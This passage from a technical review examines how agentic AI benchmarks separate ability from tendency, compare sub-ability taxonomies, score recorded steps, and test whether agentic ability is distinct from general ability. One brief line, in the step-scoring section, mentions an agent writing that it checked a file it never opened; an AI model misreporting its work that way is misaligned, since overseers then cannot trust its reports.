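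Usage data support the separation. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Users also changed their habits. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

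Anthropic points out that METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, while these 45 minutes are the time the model runs, and that nobody interrupts the model during METR's tests. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that users hold the model back by a factor of seven.

Tendency is harder to separate from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do it with a simulated set of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, its only job was to estimate the height of one block. They then compared the tower the model built with the one it should have managed, given how well it measured in the separate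 test:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the expected result if the model fully used the abilities it had shown. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as good as its measuring allows.

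All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that the formula measures a stable property of them. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier and had no scaffold designed to help them.

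Everitt and colleagues call the gap a lack of willingness, but one could also call it a lack of ability to keep working carefully when there is more to do. They ruled out text length as an explanation, and in their logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, but neither finding settles which description is better. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently fails may be pursuing the goal but not be good enough to reach it.

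An end-to-end score reflects both what an agent can do and what it tends to do, and the benchmark's rules determine how much freedom the agent has. An engineer needs to separate ability from tendency, because more training in measurement would not help a model that can already measure well but does not always do so.

### Six lists of parts

Researchers who want to know more than the success rate usually start with a list of sub-abilities. Two older lists come from benchmarks. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes T-Eval (2023) as having 23,305 test cases and dividing tool use into six sub-tasks: plan, reason, retrieve, understand, instruct and review. MMAU (Massive Multitask Agent Understanding, 2025) covers understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving and self-correction, according to Lassiter and Bent.

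The more recent lists come from surveys and a benchmark. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agentic reasoning, begin with planning, tool use and search, then add feedback and memory, through which an agent improves, and coordination between agents. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists only memory, tool use and planning. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives the five parts in its definition of an agent. *MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of assistants on a simulated phone, tests the use of tools, memory, skills and sub-agents. A skill here is a written procedure that an agent can load when needed, and a sub-agent is a more specialised agent that it can give part of the work to.

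| Sub-ability | T-Eval | MMAU | Liu, Wei and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | MobilePA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan | Plan | Planning | Planning | Planning | Name of the whole |
| Tool use | Name of the whole | – | Tool use | Tool use | Tool use | Tool use |
| Memory | – | – | Memory | Memory | Memory management | Memory usage |
| Reasoning | Reason | Reason | Name of the whole | – | Reasoning | – |
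| Checking and correcting | Review | Self-correct | Feedback | – | – | Inside tool use |
| Understanding or perceiving | Understand | Understand | – | – | Perception | – |
| Searching or retrieving | Retrieve | – | Search | Inside memory | – | Inside memory |
| Written procedures | – | – | – | Inside memory | Inside memory | Skill usage |
| Working with other agents | – | – | Coordination | – | – | Sub-agent collaboration |
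| Following instructions | Instruct | – | – | – | – | – |
| Solving problems | – | Problem-solve | – | – | – | – |

Planning appears in every list, and tool use in nearly every one. Memory is in all four lists from 2026 but in neither of the older ones. Following instructions and solving problems each appear once, although AgentBench also included following instructions among its five core abilities.

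The lists agree less than their shared terms suggest, partly because the same term can name a part in one list and the whole in another. Zhu, Wu and colleagues call the entire system a "planner" and treat the four sub-abilities as things it needs. T-Eval treats reasoning as a part of tool use, whereas Liu, Wei and colleagues treat tool use as a part of agentic reasoning.

"Memory" is the most misleading name. Huang and colleagues distinguish five kinds: sensory, working, episodic, semantic and procedural. They also separate memory inside the model, for example in its weights, from memory in outside records, and memory about the user from memory of the agent's own experience. MobilePA-Bench's memory tasks test only a small part of this, requiring the agent to look up or update stored facts about the user, such as a habit or a preference. MobilePA-Bench counts keeping track of what has happened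 so far in a task as tool use, so our refund agent could get an excellent memory score there and still refund the same customer twice.

Tool use in MobilePA-Bench is broad, covering five categories: choosing a tool and its settings, planning steps that depend on one another, tracking references and changes, handling a user who changes their mind, and recognising limits or recovering from errors. Elsewhere, at least three of these would count as planning, memory or self-correction. By contrast, MobilePA-Bench scores written procedures separately, while two of the surveys place them under memory.

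None of the lists is complete, even for refunds. T-Eval and MMAU leave out memory, and Yang and colleagues don't list error recovery separately. No list has a separate entry for knowing when to stop and ask. Yet in Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Benchmarks that start every task afresh also can't measure learning from experience, which Van Duijn and colleagues make part of what an agent is and Lassiter and Bent list as one of five dimensions.

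The parts also overlap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge about their own three categories. An agent's memory may contain old plans, its plan determines when it consults its memory, and the output of its tools becomes material for its memory. This overlap is harmless in a survey, where it only affects which chapter discusses a method. But benchmark designers have to decide which score should fall when an agent looks up the wrong record because it planned badly.

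Several of the parts aren't specific to agents. A model also needs understanding, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions to answer an ordinary exam question. Desai and colleagues could not separate reasoning from knowledge in single-response tests, so a "reasoning" score for agents may add little to what those tests already show. Recovering from a failed action, handing work over and keeping track of changes are better candidates for agent-specific abilities, because they require an environment that responds. Lassiter and Bent note that MMAU does not test agents in interactive environments, which is a serious omission for a benchmark of agents.

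### Testing one part alone

The most direct way to get a sub-score is to test one sub-ability and supply everything else. An engineer could give the refund agent a complete conversation log and ask whether the customer has already received her refund. The agent makes no tool calls in this test, so a bad tool call couldn't cause a wrong answer.

T-Eval applies the idea to tool use by breaking the process into six sub-tasks. *ToLeaP* (2025) reports T-Eval results for small open models, with most sub-scores given for both plain-text answers and answers in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. On retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.6 in plain text and 62.5 in JSON. On planning, it beat the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 67.0 to 54.1 in plain text but lost by 64.0 to 67.3 in JSON. These models are old and weak, but the reversal shows that results from one format alone can give a wrong or incomplete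 picture of which model plans better. Although T-Eval scores planning separately from the other steps, the planning score still depends on the answer format, which Desai and colleagues found to matter so much in ordinary benchmarks.

More recently, *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested skill selection in isolation, to learn how well agents choose among written skills when a company has thousands of them. The models could list, search and read the skills, and had to name the ones that applied to a task without carrying it out. The researchers added irrelevant skills until a model's accuracy fell clearly and stayed down, which happened at about 45 irrelevant skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Claude Opus 4.7. The content of the irrelevant skills also mattered. With 50 of them, GPT-5.5's selection score was 0.84 if they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 if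 they closely resembled the right skill.

No end-to-end benchmark could have produced such a clean result, since tool errors and crashes would have obscured it. But the result doesn't show how much a wrong selection reduces task success. Zhu, Mao and colleagues also ran complete tasks, with and without five irrelevant skills. The additions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score from 98 to 78, but its success rate only from 72% to 70%. Presumably it often opened a wrong skill and then switched to the right one. The isolated test can't measure this kind of recovery because it happens only in a complete run.

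An isolated test can also overstate a model's ability. In Everitt and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks when that was the whole task. When they first had to work out the arrangement themselves, they did no better than the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built as well within the larger task as they did separately. The error therefore varies between models, and subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct it. Our refund agent might likewise answer every question about a finished log correctly but never look at the log in its own conversations.

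### Sorting whole tasks by ability

Researchers can preserve the interaction between abilities by leaving tasks whole, labelling each with the abilities it requires, and averaging the results for each label. This takes little extra work, because existing runs can be reused once the tasks are labelled. However, failing a task lowers the score for every ability it is labelled with, even if only one of them caused the failure.

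Suppose all of 100 refund tasks require tool use and 60 of them also require memory. An agent uses tools perfectly but fails 30 of the memory tasks because it forgets something. Its memory score is correctly 50%, but its tool-use score is 70%, even though it never made a mistake with a tool. A second agent that uses tools equally well but has a worse memory will get a lower tool-use score too. Across many agents, the two scores will therefore correlate even if the abilities are unrelated.

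MobilePA-Bench reduces this problem by assigning each of its 1,705 tasks to only one of its four abilities. The agents have 212 tools for things like messages, alarms and settings. Some of the best-known models have clearly different patterns of scores across the four abilities.

| Model | Tool use | Memory | Skills | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.8 | 74.7 | 93.3 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.6 | 71.8 | 83.0 | 59.6 |
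| Claude Fable 5 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 65.7 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Average of 14 models | 73.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 | 54.2 |

No model leads in all four columns. GPT-6-Astra beats Claude Fable 5 by 24 points on skills but trails it by almost 15 on sub-agents. Nobody has checked that the four sets of tasks are equally difficult, so the averages don't show that agents are worse at working with sub-agents than at using tools.

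Some of the scores also correlate more closely than others. Across the 13 models in the main results, the correlation is about 0.67 between tool use and memory, 0.60 between memory and skills, and −0.05 between skills and sub-agents. The last figure is weak evidence that working with sub-agents is a separate ability, because much of the variation in the sub-agent score may be noise, which would pull the correlation toward zero. That score rests on only 89 tasks, so chance could easily move it by 5 points, and its standard deviation across the models is only 6 points.

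A task scored under one label can still require several abilities. Zhu, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent met a task's memory requirements, such as looking up the right facts, separately from whether it finished the task. Qwen-3.8-Max failed 101 of the 376 memory tasks. In 35 of those failures, about a third, it had met the memory requirements, so something else went wrong, and in some cases that was probably a mistake with tools. The skill scores have the same problem in a more extreme form. When the agents had to load a skill before doing anything else, Gemini 3.6 Flash loaded the right one 98.5% of the time but completed only 68.5% of the tasks with it. Improving how it finds skills would therefore prevent few of its failures.

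Scores can also differ widely between tasks grouped under the same label. GLM-5.3 scored 94.5% on tool-use tasks that involve tracking references and 67.0% on those that involve limits and errors. This 27.5-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between the four official scores, so it isn't obvious why tool use should be one sub-ability rather than several.

### Scoring the steps of a recorded run

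A researcher can also let the agent do the whole task and then score the record of what it did. This keeps the interaction and gives each step its own score. *SkillCoach* scores four parts of using skills this way: choosing them, following their key steps, doing things in the right order, and checking the result before submitting it. A separate program determines whether the final result is correct.

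For choosing skills, the score is

selection = 2c / (s + r)

where s is the number of skills the agent selected, r is the number the task requires, and c is the number of correct ones among those selected. An agent that needs one skill and opens it along with an irrelevant one gets 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. For the key steps, the score is the share that the agent completed, weighted by importance. A step earns credit only if the record contains evidence of it, so an agent gains nothing by writing that it has checked a file it never opened.

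These scores show differences that the success rate does not. Adding five irrelevant skills reduced the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B only from 18% to 14%, but its selection score fell from 92 to 44. Its score for following the steps hardly changed (47.2 to 44.5). So the added skills mainly made it worse at finding the right procedure, though it was already poor at carrying one out. GPT-5.5 lost less in selection (100 to 96) than in following (80.0 to 71.8) and checking (100 to 84).

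There is also some evidence that the step scores measure what they are named for. Zhu, Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of successful runs, and its success rate rose from 14% to 18%. When they used only successful runs that also had very high step scores, it rose to 32%. When they left the score for following key steps out of the selection, it reached only 16%. Models therefore seem to learn more from runs that reach the right result by a good process than from runs chosen for the result alone. The experiment was small and needs repeating.

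Step scoring is unreliable when a task has more than one good solution, because an agent that succeeds without following the listed key steps loses points. *SkillCoach* describes some successes outside the intended procedure as trial and error. They may be, but an experienced agent might also know a shortcut. Automatically generated lists also miss steps. Even after a language model had revised them, the lists in *SkillCoach* covered only 84% of the key points that human annotators had identified.

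MobilePA-Bench gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Its 200 skill tasks come in two versions. In one, the agent has to load a skill before it can do anything else. In the other, it can also use tools directly, and any valid solution counts. Zhu, Wu and colleagues recorded how often agents both took the reference route and finished the task. This rate was lower for all 14 models in the version that allowed other routes, by 55.5 percentage points for Qwen-3.7-Max. They warn that the difference doesn't measure a drop in success, since agents that took another valid route still passed. A benchmark that scored every agent against the reference route would have recorded many of those passes as failures.

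Simpler measures rest on the same assumption. Lassiter and Bent describe the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. The scorer therefore has to know the best tool at each point. For a common navigation measure, the scorer needs to know only the length of the shortest route. The measure multiplies success (1 or 0) by that length divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that reaches its goal in 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 0.5. Any successful route earns some credit, but the result is again a single number, which doesn't show why the agent took a longer route.

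For refunds, the engineer could check the record for less than a full list of steps. The agent must read the refund policy and look up the order before it pays, but it can do those two things in either sequence, and a scorer that required one sequence would penalise a good agent. MobilePA-Bench similarly sets in advance what is checked for each task: the tool calls where the exact operations matter, the final state of the phone where several routes are acceptable, and the agent's behaviour where the task is to ask, recommend or hand over. This makes the scores less detailed where agents have the most freedom in how they work.

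## Do agentic benchmarks measure an ability of their own?

Agentic ability may not differ from what ordinary benchmarks measure, although scoring an agent's planning, memory or tool use assumes that it does. A model that is good at mathematics and science may be good at handling refunds for the same reasons, in which case an agentic benchmark would just be a more expensive test of general ability. If agentic ability is distinct, agentic benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and those rankings should differ noticeably from the rankings on ordinary benchmarks (discriminant validity).

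Desai and colleagues couldn't check whether agentic benchmarks measure a separate ability because they excluded every benchmark that requires more than one response. Some analyses that include agentic benchmarks find a small, separate agentic dimension, but whether it appears depends heavily on the method.

### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch AI estimated one from the five models with the most similar results.

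The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even (the twelve largest run from 0.19 to 0.30), so it is close to an overall average. The second component is much smaller. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
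| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models that score highest on the component are all Anthropic's, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's. The analyst first interpreted the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and possibly bad at mathematics too. A colleague who saw the same weights said that it simply distinguished Claude models from the others.

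"Bad" here means worse than the model's general level would suggest. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, and since the first has only positive weights, the second must have some negative ones. The method therefore always sets one group of benchmarks against another, and the empirical finding is that the agentic benchmarks ended up in the same group.

The four agentic benchmarks in the table account for only 54% of the second component's squared weights, which add up to 1. SWE-bench Verified is also agentic, but its weight on this component is not among the largest, although it has a weight of 0.23 on the first. The second component may therefore have more to do with operating computers and office software than with agentic work in general.

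In a parallel analysis, which compares each component with those from random data, the second component was borderline significant. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may also have made it look stronger. If a Claude model has no score on OSWorld, the most similar models are likely to include other Claude models, and filling the gap from their scores makes the family look more uniform than the observed scores show. The comparison with random data doesn't correct for this.

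Even a real second component could reflect companies' priorities rather than how abilities are organised. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the dominance of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without similar investment there. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

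That argument matters for agentic ability because a correlation between scores doesn't show whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. If every company trained its models equally hard on agentic tasks and on mathematics, the two sets of scores would correlate almost perfectly, even if training on one did nothing for the other. In that case, an engineer who wanted a better refund agent would still have to train it on agentic tasks.

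### Four abilities instead of one

An extension of Epoch's index from the summer of 2026 gives each model four abilities. It also adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as further test-takers. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities to different degrees, and the expected score depends on their weighted sum. The analysts named the resulting axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most purely:

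- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath.
- **Agentic capabilities:** GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, where models work through long tasks.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

Agentic benchmarks do form an axis here, and the version with four abilities predicts withheld scores far better than the version with one. But much of that advantage may come from including human test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single ability can't produce both. This difference between people and models is a good reason to have more than one axis, but evidence for a separate agentic ability would have to come from differences among models.

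The data are also too sparse to determine the axes without added assumptions. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the program converged on two different sets of axes. They produced the same set only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. With three axes, the results varied between runs even under both assumptions.

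The agentic axis remained the least settled of the four. Four of the ten final runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently from the other six, but only on the agentic axis. The human groups also moved most on that axis, because few people have taken agentic benchmarks.

Timing may also explain part of the separation. Eight of the benchmarks that define the question-answering axis have no scores from models released after mid-2024, while newer benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro mostly have scores from recent models. When two groups of benchmarks share few models, they can easily appear to measure two abilities because there is little data to show otherwise.

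### A test with rules fixed in advance

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) avoids the problem of missing scores by using only models with scores on all twelve of its benchmarks for its main results. The data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests all models itself in the same setup. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to meet Zhu's coverage rule, and 96 had all twelve.

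Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks measure something that exams do not. Four of the twelve benchmarks counted as economic: GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, where agents work at a command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, two successors to τ-bench that test customer-service agents. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific problems and coding, long documents, and following instructions. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because its result is interesting.

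The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required, so only one factor was kept. The same was true after Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date. By the preset rule, the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

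The economic group differs from an agentic one, though. GDPval is in the economic group because it represents paid work, whether or not the model has to act in an environment to do it. Terminal-Bench Hard is as agentic as Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu's original plan had counted it as economic, but it is in the scientific coding group. An analyst looking for agentic ability would have grouped the benchmarks differently, but the verdict would have been the same, because a rule that yields one factor for all twelve benchmarks leaves no second factor for any group.

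A more serious problem is that the rule can miss a distinct ability. Suppose that four of the twelve benchmarks measure agentic ability and eight measure academic ability. Suppose also that benchmarks of the same ability correlate at 0.8, and that the two abilities correlate at 0.8. Benchmarks of different abilities then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The second eigenvalue is 1.04, far below 1.57, so parallel analysis would find only one factor. With 96 models, it would find both only if the abilities correlated at less than about 0.67. Zhu's result is therefore good evidence against an agentic ability that has little to do with general ability, but not against one that is closely related to it.

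Zhu also looked at what happens with three factors, more than the rule allows. One of them appears in the paper as "agentic and work-realistic", and these benchmarks have the highest loadings on it after the adjustment for date:

| Benchmark | Loading |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 1.01 |
| GDPval | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0.69 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 |

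(A loading can exceed 1 when the factors are correlated, as these are.) The factor looks like agentic ability, except that AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises wrong answers, has a higher loading than both customer-service benchmarks. Perhaps knowing when not to guess helps an agent too. The loadings are also very uncertain. The interval for τ²-Bench runs from 0.10 to 0.78, so the benchmark might be almost unrelated to the factor.

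### Predicting a benchmark from the others

To test a fourth hypothesis, about prediction, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. One version used the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors calculated from them. In each case Zhu fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, on four-fifths of the models and tested it on the remaining fifth.

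The average alone accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors for 80.8%. With each benchmark's scores scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

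The result reversed when Zhu replaced ridge regression with two methods based on decision trees. Using three factors then raised the error, by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better with either set of inputs and because 96 models are few for methods as flexible as decision trees. However, the plan had not specified a method, so Zhu made this choice after seeing the data.

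Zhu concludes that the two kinds of test disagree, since the economic benchmarks form no factor but a single index misses something that helps predict them. The gain in prediction is some evidence that the twelve benchmarks involve more than one ability, but much weaker evidence that agentic ability is one of them. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, more than for the economic ones. Terminal-Bench and the customer-service benchmarks were also still among the eleven predictors when Zhu withheld GDPval. Zhu says that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

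The gain could also come from how the benchmarks are weighted. A plain average counts every benchmark equally, whereas a regression on three factors can give some benchmarks more weight than others. If all twelve measured a single ability, but some measured it more precisely, a weighted combination would still predict better than the plain average. Comparing the three factors with the best single weighted index would help rule this out.

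The largest prediction errors, however, hint at a separate agentic ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse on GDPval than its other scores implied, while Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning did better than implied. Zhu thinks GDPval may reward agentic behaviour that the other benchmarks capture only indirectly. A few unusual models can't establish that, but they give researchers a specific explanation to test.

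### Do agentic benchmarks agree with one another?

The Messier corpus offers a different kind of evidence because nearly all of its 30 benchmarks are agentic. Krsteski and colleagues assembled results for 745 agents, built from 343 models and 221 scaffolds. They sorted the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, operating graphical interfaces, and function calling (choosing and using software functions). If agentic ability is a single ability, models that do well in one group should also do well in the others.

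Krsteski and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately for each group of benchmarks. For the 55 models with results in at least two groups, the first principal component accounted for 54.8% of the variation, and it took three components to reach 80%. Across individual benchmarks, the first component accounted for only 25.0% to 33.5%, depending on how many models a benchmark had to cover to be included. In the version with the most benchmarks, it took eight components to reach 80%. They conclude that the benchmarks share a common signal, but no single ranking can represent all of them.

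Set beside the other analyses, these figures are strikingly low:

| Analysis | First component's share | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks, 96 configurations | 79.4% | None |
| Krsteski and colleagues, 5 groups, 55 models | 54.8% | Filled with the average |
| Epoch AI, benchmarks since 2023 | About 50% | Estimated from similar models |
| Krsteski and colleagues, 9 to 28 benchmarks, 162 to 169 models | 25.0–33.5% | Filled with the average |

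The last column suggests that missing results explain the weaker correlations among agentic benchmarks, which is a simpler explanation than that agentic benchmarks measure many abilities and exams measure one. Most models in the corpus have results on only a few benchmarks, and Krsteski and colleagues gave a model the average score wherever it had none. A model that is excellent on one benchmark then looks mediocre on all the benchmarks it wasn't tested on, which weakens the correlations.

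If the gaps are random and a share q of the scores is present, filling in the rest with averages shrinks a true correlation of r to about qr. With half the scores missing, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.4. The largest table in the analysis has 169 models and 28 benchmarks, or 4,732 cells. The whole corpus contains results for only 1,063 agent-benchmark combinations, so at most about 22% of these cells can hold a real score.

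Suppose a single ability strongly influenced scores on all 28 benchmarks, so that every pair correlated at 0.8. In a complete table, the first component would account for 81% of the variation. If averages filled 78% of the cells, the correlations would shrink to about 0.18 and the first component would account for about 21%, which is less than Krsteski and colleagues found. This calculation assumes random gaps, and the real gaps are not random, so the true effect may be larger or smaller. But their low percentages are not evidence against a single ability.

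The mixture of scaffolds probably lowers the correlations further. For each model and benchmark, Krsteski and colleagues kept the scaffold with the best result. A model's programming score may come from a scaffold that a specialist team spent months refining, while its office work score comes from a basic one. Popular models also get more chances at a high score, because more teams have tried them. The leaderboard that Zhu used tests every model in the same setup, so more of the differences between its benchmarks come from the models themselves.

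Other evidence in the corpus points toward a single ability. Krsteski and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one ability per language model and one difficulty per task, a method that does not require filling gaps in the data. Its ranking of 74 language models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a mostly agentic set of tasks ranked models much as a general index does.

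This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rankings cover models of very different ages, and the Epoch index itself includes agentic benchmarks. The corpus also includes benchmarks that aren't agentic, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and MathArena, which uses competition problems. And a statistical model that assumes a single ability can't test whether one is enough. A better check would run models released within a few months of one another in the same scaffold on every benchmark, then compare their scores on agentic benchmarks with their scores on exams. Zhu's data on 96 configurations come closest, but they cover only a handful of agentic benchmarks.

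### The model's ability or the agent's?

These analyses mostly attribute an agent's score to its model. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) instead estimate an ability for the model and another for the scaffold. They use results from four coding benchmarks and assume that the probability of success is

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, θₛ is the ability of scaffold s, βⱼ is the difficulty of task j, and σ is the logistic curve. If a model has an ability of 1 and a task has a difficulty of 1, the agent should succeed 62% of the time with a scaffold of ability 0.5 and 38% of the time with a scaffold of ability −0.5. Someone who saw only these scores might think they came from two quite different models.

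Ge and colleagues tested the equation by predicting the results of agents they had left out of the data. Each of these agents combined a model and a scaffold that appeared in other agents, but not together. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
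| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A separate ability for each agent, fitted to all the data | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Adding the two abilities predicts results nearly as well as treating each agent as a unique case. This suggests that a good scaffold helps most models and that a good model does well in most scaffolds. But the first row shows that task difficulty alone gives an AUC of about 0.85, so AUC is not very sensitive to models and scaffolds that work unusually well or badly together. Ge and colleagues warn that the two abilities may stop being independent as companies train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

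Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in its own family's scaffold than in a shared one, while GLM-5.2 did worse in its own. This doesn't settle whether some models suit particular scaffolds, because DeepSeek's scaffold may be better than the shared one for every model, and GLM's may be worse for every model. Researchers would have to run each model in each scaffold to find out.

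The equation also can't divide an agent's ability into shares, such as 70% model and 30% scaffold, because adding 1 to every model's ability and subtracting 1 from every scaffold's would leave all the predictions unchanged. It can only measure how much better one model is than another in the same scaffold, or one scaffold than another with the same model. This limit is reasonable, since a model can't act without a scaffold. Engineers can still use these differences to choose between upgrades. If a new scaffold would add 0.8 to the refund agent's ability and a new model would add 0.3, the scaffold is the better upgrade.

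A leaderboard that lets each team bring its own scaffold therefore ranks agents. Its ranking supports a claim about models only if every model uses the same scaffold or someone has estimated the scaffold's contribution. Even then, the model's ability in this equation is a single number for success in agentic coding. Ge and colleagues did not compare it with scores on exams or other agentic work, so it might reflect general ability, coding ability or something specific to agents.

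### Agentic ability in hours

METR treats agentic ability as a unified construct and reports it as a time horizon, in units of human working time. The metric first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). METR's January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

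Each agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The coefficient β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and α is higher for more capable agents. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 0.8, the horizon is 2^7.5 minutes, or about three hours. The same agent has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 54 minutes.

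METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. For example, it treats 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the agent has to remember what it has tried. The horizon therefore plausibly measures the pursuit of a goal over many steps as well as the difficulty of individual steps.

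GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the newest models complete nearly all the tasks, and few of the rest are long enough to distinguish between them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

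METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker where a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An agent may thus have a long time horizon for work that a program can check and a much shorter one for work that takes judgement, a difference that a single number per agent would hide.

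### Whether equal lengths mean equal difficulty

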